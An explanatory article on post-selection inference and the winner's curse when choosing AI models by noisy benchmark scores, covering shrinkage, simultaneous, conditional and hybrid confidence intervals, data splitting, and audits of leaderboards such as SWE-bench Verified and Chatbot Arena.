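# Post-selection inference and bias when choosing AI models by noisy metrics

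## Why the option with the best estimate tends to disappoint

Post-selection inference is the branch of statistics that deals with conclusions about something the analyst chose using the same data. A common case in artificial intelligence is choosing among models by their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. A finite test measures ability with some random error, and the top scorer tends to be a model whose error was favourable, so the winning score overstates the model's ability on average. Decision analysts call this bias the optimizer's curse, and statisticians often call it the winner's curse, a name from auctions. AI safety researchers use the term regressional Goodhart for a closely related effect in systems optimized against a noisy score.

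Suppose ten AI models each answer a random sample of 500 questions, and each has a true score of 70%, meaning it would get exactly 70% right over the whole population of questions the sample is drawn from. On 500 questions, a model's observed score varies around 70% with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.05 percentage points. One model may score 68.4% and another 72.8% by chance alone.

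Someone now picks the model with the highest score. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will show about 70 + 1.54 × 2.05, or 73.2%, while its true score is still 70%. The extra 3.2 points are its inflation, which is its score on the selection set (the questions used to choose it) minus its true score. On a held-out set of fresh questions, the same model would average 70%.

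The calculation assumes that the ten errors are independent, which is doubtful if all ten models answer the same 500 questions, because an easy set raises every model's score. Each model's error can be split into a part shared by all ten and a part specific to that model. The shared part averages zero and doesn't affect which model scores highest, so only the model-specific part contributes to the bias. If the errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of that part is √(1 − ρ) times the full standard error. At a correlation of 0.5, the expected inflation drops to about 2.2 points.

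### The theorem and the size of the bias

Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed that it is general. A decision maker has *n* options with true values μ₁, …, μₙ, the values that an analysis with unlimited time and money would find. The actual analysis yields estimates V₁, …, Vₙ. These are unbiased, meaning that for any given true values, each Vᵢ averages μᵢ. Let i\* be the option with the highest estimate. Then the expected disappointment, the average of V(i\*) − μ(i\*), is never negative.

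The proof takes one line, in the version that Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Let j be the option with the highest true value. Then

V(i\*) − μ(i\*) ≥ V(i\*) − μ(j) ≥ V(j) − μ(j).

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than j, and the right one holds because no option has a higher estimate than i\*. Since V(j) is unbiased, the last expression averages zero, so the first expression averages zero or more.

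This argument doesn't assume normal errors, independence or equal noise. Only the estimate of the truly best option has to be unbiased. The bias from selection is zero only if the truly best option always gets the top estimate, and is otherwise positive. For several machine learning models evaluated on one shared validation set, *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) derives the same sign from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages.

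The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates and in direct proportion to the noise. Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, which Ben-Haim reprints, has three options that are all worth exactly zero, with independent normal errors of standard deviation one. The expected disappointment is 0.85. It is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is around two, according to a textbook passage that the blogger lukeprog quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. In the ten-model example, going from ten candidates to thirty would raise the inflation from 3.2 points to a little over 4, and a test four times as long would halve the inflation.

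The disappointment is largest when the options' true values are equal. When Smith and Winkler spaced the three true values at −Δ, 0 and +Δ, the disappointment shrank as the gap Δ widened, because the truly best option won more often. Their original figures for this were wrong because of an error in their simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published new ones in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes.

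| Gap Δ, in standard errors | Expected disappointment, corrected | Expected disappointment, as first printed | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The correction matters in practice because closely matched models can be expected to have gaps of about one standard error, where the true bias is more than double the printed one. The incorrect printed column happens to match, to within about 0.01, the average of the middle term in the proof, V(i\*) − μ(j), which compares the winning estimate with the true value of the *best* option instead of the chosen one. The difference between the two columns is therefore the value lost by sometimes choosing the wrong option. At a gap of one standard error, that loss is 0.32, more than half of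 the total disappointment.

Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of the chosen option's value, and that the option may still be a perfectly good choice. If all the scores are equally noisy and nothing else is known about the models, the one with the highest score is still the best choice.

### The auction version

The original winner's curse is older and involves competing bidders. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield who described it in 1971. Several companies bid for the drilling rights to a tract of land whose oil is worth the same to all of them, and each relies on its own experts' estimate of that value. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the most optimistic experts tends to bid the most and win. Thaler notes that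 the winner may pay more than the tract is worth and lose money, or may make a smaller profit than it expected.

Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 sealed-bid auctions in which business students bid on jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8. Although the students' guesses averaged only $5.13, the winning bids averaged $10.01, about $2 more than the jars were worth.

The arithmetic is the same as for the ten equal models, because one common value means *n* options with identical true values. But a bidder sees only its own estimate, and the selection happens through other people's bids. A bidder can correct for this by working out what the tract is worth *given that its own bid wins* and bidding on that basis. Thaler notes that fully rational bidders would do this and the curse would vanish. The correction gets harder with more rivals, because more competition is a reason both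 to bid higher and to think that a winning estimate was too high. The optimizer has no rivals, sees every estimate, and chooses among options that may differ in value. Harrison and March studied this case in 1984 under the name "postdecision surprise", a term Smith and Winkler took from them.

### Shrinking the estimates

When some scores are much noisier than others, the top-scoring option can have an inflated score and also be the wrong choice, because a noisier score is more likely to be far too high by luck. Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with what one believed beforehand.

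Suppose that before the test a model's true score μ has a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. This is the prior, and it might come from the record of earlier models of the same kind. The test then gives a score V, which is normal around μ with standard deviation *e*. By Bayes' rule the probability density of μ given V is proportional to

exp[−(μ − m)² / 2s²] × exp[−(V − μ)² / 2e²].

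The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, and its mean is at its peak, where the derivative of the exponent is zero: (m − μ)/s² + (V − μ)/e² = 0. Solving for μ gives

posterior mean = m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (V − m).

Statisticians call this shrinkage. The fraction in brackets sets how far the estimate moves from the prior mean toward the score. If the noise is small compared with the real spread of ability, the fraction is near one and the estimate is close to the score. In the ten-model example, the true scores have no spread, so the fraction is zero and every estimate returns to the prior mean of 70%.

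Shrinkage can reverse a ranking. For example, the prior might have a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 3. Model A scores 74 with a standard error of 4, roughly what a test of 120 questions gives. Model B scores 72 with a standard error of 1, which takes about 2,000 questions. Shrinkage keeps 9/25 of A's distance from the prior mean, which lowers its estimate to 68.2. It keeps 9/10 of B's distance, which gives an estimate of 71.3. B ends up about three points ahead, although its raw score was two points lower.

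Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean also removes the expected disappointment. The original estimates were unbiased given the true values, but the decision maker knows only the estimates. A reader commenting under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler on this point: "we know V but we do not know mu". The posterior mean is the average true value given the estimates. Once the estimates are fixed, so is the chosen option, and its average true value is its posterior mean. The expected gap between the posterior mean and the true value of the chosen option is therefore zero for any set of estimates, and so also zero when averaged over all of them.

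*A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) shows this in a simulation. In each of 1,000 runs, Senn drew ten true values from a standard normal distribution and added noise with variance 4, so the formula estimates each true value as one fifth of the observed value. He kept one of the ten at random in half of the runs and the one with the highest observation in the other half. The slope of true on observed values was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners, so the same formula was right for both groups even though the winners had higher observations.

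### Whose prior?

The guarantee holds only if the true values behave like draws from the prior. Ben-Haim objects that nobody says where these probability distributions should come from, and several of lukeprog's readers raised the same worry. The worry is serious because the prior can determine which option wins. In the example above, B beats A if the assumed spread of true scores is below about 7.2 points, but with a wider spread and the same test results, A is ahead again.

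Some Bayesians reply that selection itself creates no new problem for them. García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, quotes the statistician Philip Dawid, who argued in 1994 that a posterior distribution already accounts for all the data. Those data determine which option had the best estimate, so conditioning on the selection as well changes nothing, and "no further adjustment for selection is required".

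That is logically correct, but it seems to conflict with the theorem. People who want an uninformative prior often make its spread *s* very large. The fraction then approaches one and the posterior mean approaches the raw score, which is inflated when the true values are close together. García Rasines traces the conflict to the prior. A very wide prior amounts to a strong claim that the true values probably lie where selection hardly matters. When comparing models, this means assuming that their abilities differ by much more than the noise, as in the bottom row of the table above. Someone who does not believe that should not use the prior. In a comment under *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013), Dawid himself warns that selection can make Bayesian conclusions enormously more sensitive to the choice of prior.

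Senn explains why the number of candidates drops out of the formula. Someone who states a normal prior with a known mean and spread is claiming to know as much as if they had seen thousands of true values, so the scores of nine rival candidates add very little. If they are unsure about the prior mean, the rivals' scores are informative because they help show what candidates of this kind are like.

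Senn's 2008 paper gives an example with drug compounds that belong to a common class. The top compound has an observed value of 3, the others average 1, and the noise variance is half the prior variance. The simple formula gives an estimate of 2 for the top compound. With 100 compounds, Senn's two-level formula gives about 1.0 if all the prior uncertainty concerns the class as a whole, and slightly more than 2 if most of it concerns differences within the class. A single test of one compound could not distinguish these priors.

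Dawid's argument also has a limit. Senn imagines 200 measurements of one treatment, split at random into ten batches of 20, with an inference drawn from the best batch alone. Even a strict Bayesian must allow for this selection, because the nine missing batches measured the same quantity. An AI developer who runs one model ten times and publishes only the best run is selecting in the same way. García Rasines, following the statistician Daniel Yekutieli, uses exam grades to show when a Bayesian must correct for selection. A university that admits only high scorers can estimate each student's own ability with the ordinary posterior, provided that the prior is right. If it uses those students' grades to estimate the average ability at their school, it has to correct for the students it did not admit.

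With enough candidates, one can estimate the prior from the scores themselves, which is called empirical Bayes. In the normal case, the variance of the observed scores across models is s² + e² on average. The length of the test determines *e*, so subtracting e² from the observed variance gives an estimate of s². García Rasines describes a more flexible method due to Bradley Efron, which estimates the whole distribution of observed values and calculates the correction from its slope, and illustrates it with 5,000 candidates. With only ten models, the estimate of the spread is poor, and so is the correction. A user who distrusts every available prior needs guarantees that hold whatever the true scores are, and ordinary confidence intervals do not provide them for a winner. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (Hoff and Tokdar, 2025) points out that such intervals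 miss their stated coverage when the data have determined which group to report.

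## Statistical methods that stay valid after selection

In the ten-model example with independent normal errors, the usual 95% confidence interval for the winner has a coverage of only about 78%, meaning that it contains the true score in about 78% of repeated samples. The interval is the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or ±4.0 points. It misses the winner's true score of 70% whenever the largest of the ten errors exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Each error stays below that level with probability 0.975, so all ten do with probability 0.975¹⁰, or about 0.78. In practically every miss, the whole interval lies above the true score. With thirty equal models, coverage would be 47%.

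### Three questions about a winner

Someone looking at a top-scoring model may want to know how good it is, whether it is truly the best candidate, or how well the selection procedure does on average. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that these questions require different measures. The paper studies experiments that compare several treatments, but its definitions also apply to AI models. The error about the selected model is its measured score minus its true score. The error about the best model is the selected model's measured score minus the highest true score among the candidates. Regret is the highest true score minus the selected model's true score, and average regret measures the quality of the selection procedure.

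The error about the selected model equals the error about the best model plus the regret, as in Smith and Winkler's three-option example. Regret depends only on which model someone picks, so correcting the winner's score afterwards doesn't change it. Picking a model using less data increases regret. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, choosing the highest raw average gave the lowest regret whenever the treatments differed at all.

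A 95% confidence interval for the selected model's true score can have two kinds of coverage. Unconditional coverage means that the interval contains the winner's true score in 95% of all contests, whichever model wins. Conditional coverage means that it does so in 95% of the contests that a particular model wins. Suppose two models have true scores of 70 and 64, with the same noise as before, so that the weaker one wins about 2% of contests. An interval that allows for two candidates by the Bonferroni method, explained below, covers the winner's true score in at least 95% of all contests, but in only about 76% of those that the weaker model wins.

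In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain when conditional coverage is needed. Someone who assesses drug A *because* it won a trial needs it. Unconditional coverage may be enough for someone who asks whether the winning treatment's efficacy has changed, whichever treatment won.

### Intervals that hold for every candidate at once

Much of the theory comes from regression, where an analyst tries different combinations of predictors for an outcome and reports the one that looks best. A submodel is a regression equation that uses some of the available predictors. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid Post-Selection Inference*, start from the observation that each submodel has its own target coefficients. In their example, younger people may be less likely than older people to buy a high-tech gadget, but more likely to buy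 it than older people with the same income. The coefficient of age then has opposite signs in the submodel with age alone and in the one with age and income, and both are correct because they measure different things.

If μ is the vector of expected outcomes and X_M holds the predictors in submodel M, the target is

β_M = (X_Mᵀ X_M)⁻¹ X_Mᵀ μ,

the coefficients of the best linear approximation to μ that those predictors allow. This is well defined even if no submodel is correct. With *p* predictors there are up to *p* × 2^(p−1) such coefficients, or 5,120 for ten predictors.

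Let t(j, M) be the error in the estimated coefficient of predictor *j* in submodel M, divided by its standard error. The analyst looks at the data and selects some submodel M̂. Whatever the method of selection,

max over j in M̂ of |t(j, M̂)| ≤ max over all M and j of |t(j, M)|,

because the right side is a maximum over a list that includes everything on the left. Now let K be the smallest number that the right side stays below with probability at least 1 − α. If the analyst reports each selected coefficient as its estimate plus or minus K standard errors, all these intervals are correct together with probability at least 1 − α.

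This method doesn't require a description of how the submodel was selected. The analyst may have run several algorithms, looked at plots and then dropped a variable because it was expensive to collect. The method does require a list of possible submodels fixed in advance, normal errors with equal variance, and an estimate of that variance that is independent of the coefficient estimates.

These intervals are wider than ordinary confidence intervals. If the predictors are uncorrelated, each coefficient has the same value in every submodel, so there are only *p* different coefficients and K grows like √(log p). For some sets of correlated predictors, K grows as fast as √p. An analyst who searches for the submodel with the single most significant coefficient needs the full K, but it is larger than necessary for milder kinds of selection. Computing K accurately is practical for up to about twenty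 predictors.

*Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues, 2018) proves that protection against arbitrary selection is equivalent to simultaneous inference, so no weaker guarantee is enough. The paper's method does not assume normal errors or equal variance, and its computing time grows only in proportion to *p*. But it produces joint regions for the coefficients, which do not directly give a plus-or-minus interval for each one.

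With ten AI models, the Bonferroni method divides the permitted error rate of 5% equally, so the interval for each model's true score has an error rate of 0.5%. The chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses its model's true score is at most the sum, 5%, however strongly the errors are correlated. The multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to 2.81, which widens each interval from ±4.0 points to ±5.8. The interval is valid for the winner and also for a runner-up chosen because it is cheaper to run. The width grows slowly with the number of models, to ±7.1 points for a hundred and ±8.3 for a thousand. But the count has to include every model that could have been selected, including those that a developer tested and discarded.

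Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, criticize such intervals because they are centred on the inflated score and so must be wide enough to make up for the bias. In the ten-model example, the winner's score is above its true score 99.9% of the time, which makes the upper half of the interval nearly useless. Perry and colleagues simulated 100 normal observations with equal means, adding some random noise before picking the largest. Even the narrowest possible interval centred on the selected observation, which nobody could compute without knowing the truth, was wider on average than intervals based on conditioning.

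### Conditioning on the win

Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, state the principle behind the conditional approach: "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In their example, scientists test only effects whose estimates are more than one standard error from zero. The usual cutoff of 1.96 then gives false positives for 16% of the tested effects that are truly zero. Raising the cutoff to 2.41 brings the rate back to 5%.

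The lasso is a regression method that minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients. The penalty makes many coefficients exactly zero, and the predictors with nonzero coefficients form the selected submodel. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016) showed in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* that the lasso selects a particular submodel, with particular signs for its coefficients, exactly when the data vector *y* satisfies a set of linear inequalities, Ay ≤ b. These inequalities confine *y* to a polyhedron, a region with flat sides.

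A coefficient estimate is a weighted sum of the data *y*. If this sum varies while the part of the data independent of it stays fixed, *y* moves along a straight line. The line lies inside the polyhedron along a single stretch with at most two endpoints. Given the selection, the estimate therefore follows a normal distribution cut off at those endpoints, called a truncated normal. A confidence interval contains the target values for which the observed estimate would not be surprising under the corresponding truncated normal. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) applies the same method to procedures that build a regression step by step, such as forward stepwise regression, which adds one predictor at a time.

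Picking the top AI model is a simpler case. The winner's score must be at least as high as each of the others, and these are linear inequalities too. If the errors are independent, the cut-off point is the runner-up's score. Suppose that the winner scored 76 and the runner-up 74. Ignoring selection, a one-sided 95% lower bound on the winner's true score is 76 − 1.645 × 2.05, or 72.6. The conditional bound is the value of μ that solves

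P(X ≥ 76 given X ≥ 74) = [1 − Φ((76 − μ)/2.05)] / [1 − Φ((74 − μ)/2.05)] = 0.05,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The solution is about 69.3. A model with that true score would reach 74 about 1.1% of the time and 76 about 0.05% of the time, so even among its wins a score of 76 would be unusual.

If the runner-up scored 75.5, the bound drops to about 51. A model that beat 75.5 by luck would typically win by a small margin, so a half-point win would be surprisingly large only if the model's true score were extremely low. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) cites a proof by Danijel Kivaranovic and Hannes Leeb that the expected length of these intervals is infinite.

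The figure of 51 also depends on assumptions that are unreliable so far from the observed scores. The calculation treats the noise as exactly normal with a fixed standard error. At a true score of 51, it compares the chances of scoring 75.5 and 76, which are both smaller than 10⁻³⁰, and the normal curve describes 500 right-or-wrong answers poorly at such extremes. The standard error also changes with the true score, and would be 2.24 points at 51%. If the models answered the same questions, the calculation also needs the correlations between their errors.

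### Hybrid intervals and the zoom correction

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, limit the width of conditional intervals by combining them with simultaneous ones. They allot half a percentage point of the permitted 5% error to a simultaneous interval. This interval has 99.5% coverage and, for ten independent models, extends 7.1 points either side of the score. They then condition on the model having won and on its true score lying inside the simultaneous interval. The resulting hybrid interval can't extend beyond the simultaneous one, so in the example its lower end is never below 68.9.

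The table gives one-sided 95% lower bounds for a winner at 76, with the same split of the error for the hybrid bound.

| Runner-up's score | Uncorrected | Bonferroni, ten models | Conditional | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 72.6 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 72.4 |
| 74 | 72.6 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| 75.5 | 72.6 | 70.7 | 51 | 68.9 |

When the winner is well ahead, the conditional and hybrid bounds need almost no correction, while Bonferroni still corrects for all ten candidates. In a close race, Bonferroni gives the highest lower bound, though the two-sided hybrid interval is slightly shorter. With the runner-up at 74, the hybrid interval runs from 69.2 to 80.0 and Bonferroni's from 70.2 to 81.8. The hybrid interval is shorter only because its upper limit is lower, which helps least when the concern is an inflated score.

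The hybrid interval guarantees unconditional coverage but not conditional coverage. It still requires approximately normal estimates whose variances and correlations are known or can be estimated. Berman and colleagues found that its intervals were wider than necessary in their simulations.

Andrews and colleagues tried the methods on JOBSTART, a trial of job training for school dropouts at 13 US sites in the 1980s. The programme in San Jose raised participants' earnings over two years by more than $6,500, while the other sites showed little effect. A later attempt to copy it at 12 new sites had an estimated effect of −$1,135. In simulations modelled on the trial, ordinary 95% intervals covered the winner's true effect less than 82% of the time. In the actual data, however, San Jose was so far ahead that the conditional and hybrid corrections moved its estimate by no more than $3, so the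 winner's curse alone could not explain the failed replication. The simultaneous interval was 47% longer than the ordinary one.

Conditional coverage required much wider intervals in their second application, which selected neighbourhoods in 50 US areas by the estimated prospects of children who grow up there. The average interval was 1.13 percentile points wide without correction, 3.58 with the hybrid method and 21.46 with the conditional one. Shrinkage with a normal prior estimated from the data did not give reliable coverage. In simulations, its nominal 95% intervals covered the true values between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the area, and coverage was lower on average where the true values were further from normal.

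The zoom correction of Zrnic and Fithian requires only a limit on how often each score is wrong by more than a given amount, so the errors needn't be normal and their correlations needn't be known. The method tests every possible list of true scores against the observed ones. In each test, a model far below the best on the list gets a wide margin, half its distance from the best. This uses almost none of the permitted error rate and leaves nearly all of it for the close contenders. The winner's interval contains every true score the winner has on any list that passes the test.

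With unknown correlations, the lower end of this interval equals the Bonferroni limit unless some model trails the winner by more than four Bonferroni margins. In the ten-model example that is 23 points, so the zoom correction does not raise the lower limit when the ten models are closely matched. If eight of the ten were 30 points behind, the lower margin would shrink from 5.8 points to 4.6, about what Bonferroni gives for two models. The correction therefore helps most with long lists that include many weak models.

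The same test gives a set of models that contains the truly best one with 95% confidence. In the closely matched example, the set includes every model within 11.5 points of the top. Like the Bonferroni interval, the zoom interval has only unconditional coverage. Zrnic and Fithian say that the hybrid method is usually more powerful where its assumptions hold, and they suggest using the zoom correction as its first step.

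### Splitting the data, or randomizing the choice

Data splitting avoids this machinery. The analyst picks the winner on one part of the data and estimates its true score on the rest. Since the second part had no influence on the choice, an ordinary interval is valid, even conditional on which model won. Normality matters only as much as it does for any ordinary interval, but the two parts must be independent. Fithian and colleagues note that this can be impossible with data that are correlated over time or space. A benchmark with several questions about the same passage has a similar problem if the split separates those questions.

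In the ten-model example, choosing a model on 250 questions and estimating its score on the other 250 gives an interval of ±5.7 points, almost the same as Bonferroni's ±5.8. The split interval has an unbiased midpoint, and its width doesn't depend on the number of candidates, so with a thousand models it is much narrower than Bonferroni's ±8.3. However, splitting makes the choice worse, because the scores used to pick the winner are about 41% noisier. In the JOBSTART simulations, the true effect at the selected site was $514 lower on average when the choice used half the data instead of all of it, a drop of more than a quarter.

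Cross-fitting recovers part of this loss by swapping the two halves and averaging the results. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, it removed bias best when the treatments were equal or nearly equal, but the uncorrected estimate did best when they differed a lot. Correcting for bias also tends to make an estimate more variable, so a company comparing a new option with its current one may get a less conclusive answer.

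Fithian and colleagues point out that data splitting discards more information than necessary. The half of the data used to pick the winner also contains information about how good the winner is, but splitting leaves that half out of the inference. Their alternative, data carving, also selects on part of the data but then uses all of the data for inference, conditioning only on the fact that the first part led to this selection. For a broad class of standard distributions, they show that tests based on carving are more powerful than tests based on splitting.

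Bakshi and colleagues randomize the selection itself. They pick each model with probability proportional to exp[score / (τ × spread)], where the spread is the standard deviation of the models' scores and τ controls the amount of randomness. With a small τ, the method nearly always picks the top scorer. For ten models, setting τ to *q* / log 10 keeps the picked model's score within *q* spreads of the top score on average. If the spread is 2 points and *q* is 0.1, the picked model scores at most 0.2 points below the top scorer on average.

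The analyst knows these probabilities exactly and can multiply the ordinary distribution of the winner's score by them to get its distribution given the selection. A smooth weight replaces the sharp cut-off at the runner-up's score, so a near tie no longer makes the interval very wide. The coverage is conditional on the selection, and Bakshi and colleagues prove that it also holds for non-normal data in large samples.

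In their first simulation, which used normal data, the purely conditional intervals were about six times as long as theirs. Data splitting gave intervals closer to theirs in length but led to noticeably worse selections, and the zoom correction missed its target coverage conditional on which option won. Randomizing is awkward for a public ranking because two analysts with identical scores can announce different winners.

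## What audits of AI leaderboards have found

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their scores on a benchmark. Selection can inflate these scores in two ways. Readers pick out the top entry from many visible ones, and a developer may have picked that entry from variants it tested privately. Outsiders can estimate the first effect from published results, but the second is harder to estimate because they don't know how many variants the developer tested.

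### How much the top scores are inflated

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the first effect on 14 benchmarks. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Its leaderboard had 173 entries in a February 2026 snapshot, each combining a model with the software that runs it. Two entries tied for first, each solving 396 tasks (79.2%).

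With an unlimited supply of new tasks, one could hold the contest again and again and see how far each winner's score exceeds its true score. The bootstrap imitates this by treating the 500 existing tasks as the whole population:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some come up more than once.
2. Score all 173 entries on the drawn tasks and rank them again.
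3. Take the new winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract its score on the full benchmark.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73. A score based on 268 tasks is noisier than one based on 500, and this factor scales the excess back down.

The result is 0.9 points, which lowers the top score to 78.3%.

The method draws fewer than 500 tasks because of near ties. A bootstrap treats the observed scores as the true scores, so a gap that arose by luck looks like a real difference in ability. Smaller samples are noisier, which reduces the influence of such gaps on which model wins. Xu and colleagues prove that the correction removes the main part of the bias if the number of tasks drawn grows without limit but becomes a vanishing fraction of the total. Here the method draws more than half of the total, so the proof gives limited assurance and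 the practical checks matter more.

One check ranked the models on a random half of each benchmark's tasks and scored the leader on the other half, using 200 splits per benchmark. The leader's two scores differed by an average of 2.38 points across the 14 benchmarks, and by 0.73 points after the correction. Halving a benchmark makes the inflation about 1.4 times as large, so 2.38 is too high for the full leaderboards. The other check was a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores. There, the correction cut the winner's average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical size of the error fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because subtracting an average doesn't account for how lucky a particular winner was.

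During 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and 7 of these rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. This comparison is only a rough guide, because each earlier record was inflated too, and a new record should be judged against the noise in the difference between its score and the previous record.

The resamples also show how uncertain the order is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues give each entry an interval containing at least 80% of its ranks across the resamples. For both leaders, this interval runs from 1 to 6. They group entries into tiers so that all the intervals in a tier share at least one rank. The leading tier has 13 entries, or 24 if the intervals contain 95% of the ranks.

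| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (answer quality) | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 (answer quality) | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

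Across all 14 benchmarks, the adjustment ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it exceeds one point on seven of them. It depends far more on the number of tasks than on the number of models, as the theory predicts. The adjustment is three points for Tau2 Airline, which has only seven models, and about half a point for AlpacaEval 2, which has 208.

The method allows any correlation between models on the same task, but it assumes that the list of models is fixed and that tasks are drawn independently from one population. Tasks from the same repository may resemble each other, so Xu and colleagues also tried resampling schemes that account for this. These schemes gave an adjustment of 1.16 to 1.20 points for SWE-bench Verified, compared with 1.12 for ordinary resampling in the same set of runs. The difference from the headline 0.9 suggests that the estimate is accurate to within a few tenths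 of a point at best. The estimate also excludes variation between runs of the same model and any bias from test questions that leaked into training data. The method may overcorrect when the true gaps between models are about as large as the noise.

### Whether the winner is the best model

A model whose winning score is inflated may still be the best one available. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, examines how often this is true, using data modelled on six tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models. Depending on the task, the reported winner was the truly best model in 0% to 58% of resamplings of the test prompts. The paper recommends publishing a set of models that contains the best one with 95% confidence. For these tasks, the sets contained 8 to 35 models.

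One can build a set of models that could be the best by testing the hypothesis that each model is the best and keeping every model that the data do not rule out. *The Leaderboard Lottery* does this with a bootstrap that keeps all the models' results on a prompt together. Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, use data splitting, which is easier to follow. To test model A, they use one half of the questions to find the strongest other model. They then remove A from the set if that model beats it on the other half by more than chance would explain.

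No correction for the number of models is necessary, because the set fails only if an error in the best model's own test leaves that model out. That test has a 5% error rate.

These sets can be large even with a reasonable number of questions. Suppose that each half has 250 questions and that on a fifth of them, only one of A and its rival answers correctly. The standard error of the gap between them is √(0.2/250), or 2.8 points, so A stays in the set unless it trails by more than 1.645 × 2.8, or 4.7 points. On many leaderboards, a large group of models is within that distance of the top. But choosing the wrong model from a closely matched group sacrifices little performance, so regret can be low even when the chance of finding the best model is low.

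Some leaderboards have a clear winner. *MS MARCO* (2021) bootstrapped two leaderboards for search systems, one with 5,793 test queries. The top entry on each stayed in the top three in all 1,000 resamples.

Another kind of visible selection is checking the standings during an evaluation and stopping once they seem decisive. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranking 200 times. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement about the ranks in 30% to 51% of runs.

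Their remedy is a set of imaginary bets. For every pair of models, a gambler stakes a fraction of their capital on each question, betting that the first model will outscore the second. If the first model is no better, the capital can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%. Reaching that level is therefore good evidence that the first model is better, however often anyone checked the results. The full method combines the bets for all pairs so that, with 95% confidence, every statement about the ranking is correct at the same time. It needs a fixed list of models and, on a fixed benchmark, questions in random order.

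### Hidden variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users give a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. A model with a 10-point lead over another wins about 51.4% of their contests, and a model with a 100-point lead wins 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers were testing many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena at once. The researchers collected head-to-head battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

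A developer who tests many variants of a model can publish only the best one. Singh and colleagues simulated how much this raises the score. In the version of their paper that the Arena team criticized, the gain was about 100 points. In the main text of the revised version, the gain is about 50 points from 20 variants that differ in quality, although a summary box still lists 100 points from ten variants.

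"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a live test on Chatbot Arena. Two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena correctly replied that the difference between the two identical copies is ordinary noise, since their intervals overlap. The published margins are about ±21 points, and if they are 95% intervals, two identical models will differ by 12 points on average. But a developer can exploit noise of this size by submitting the same model twice. The 38-point gap between the two larger versions is about 2.2 standard errors, which is moderate evidence of a real difference.

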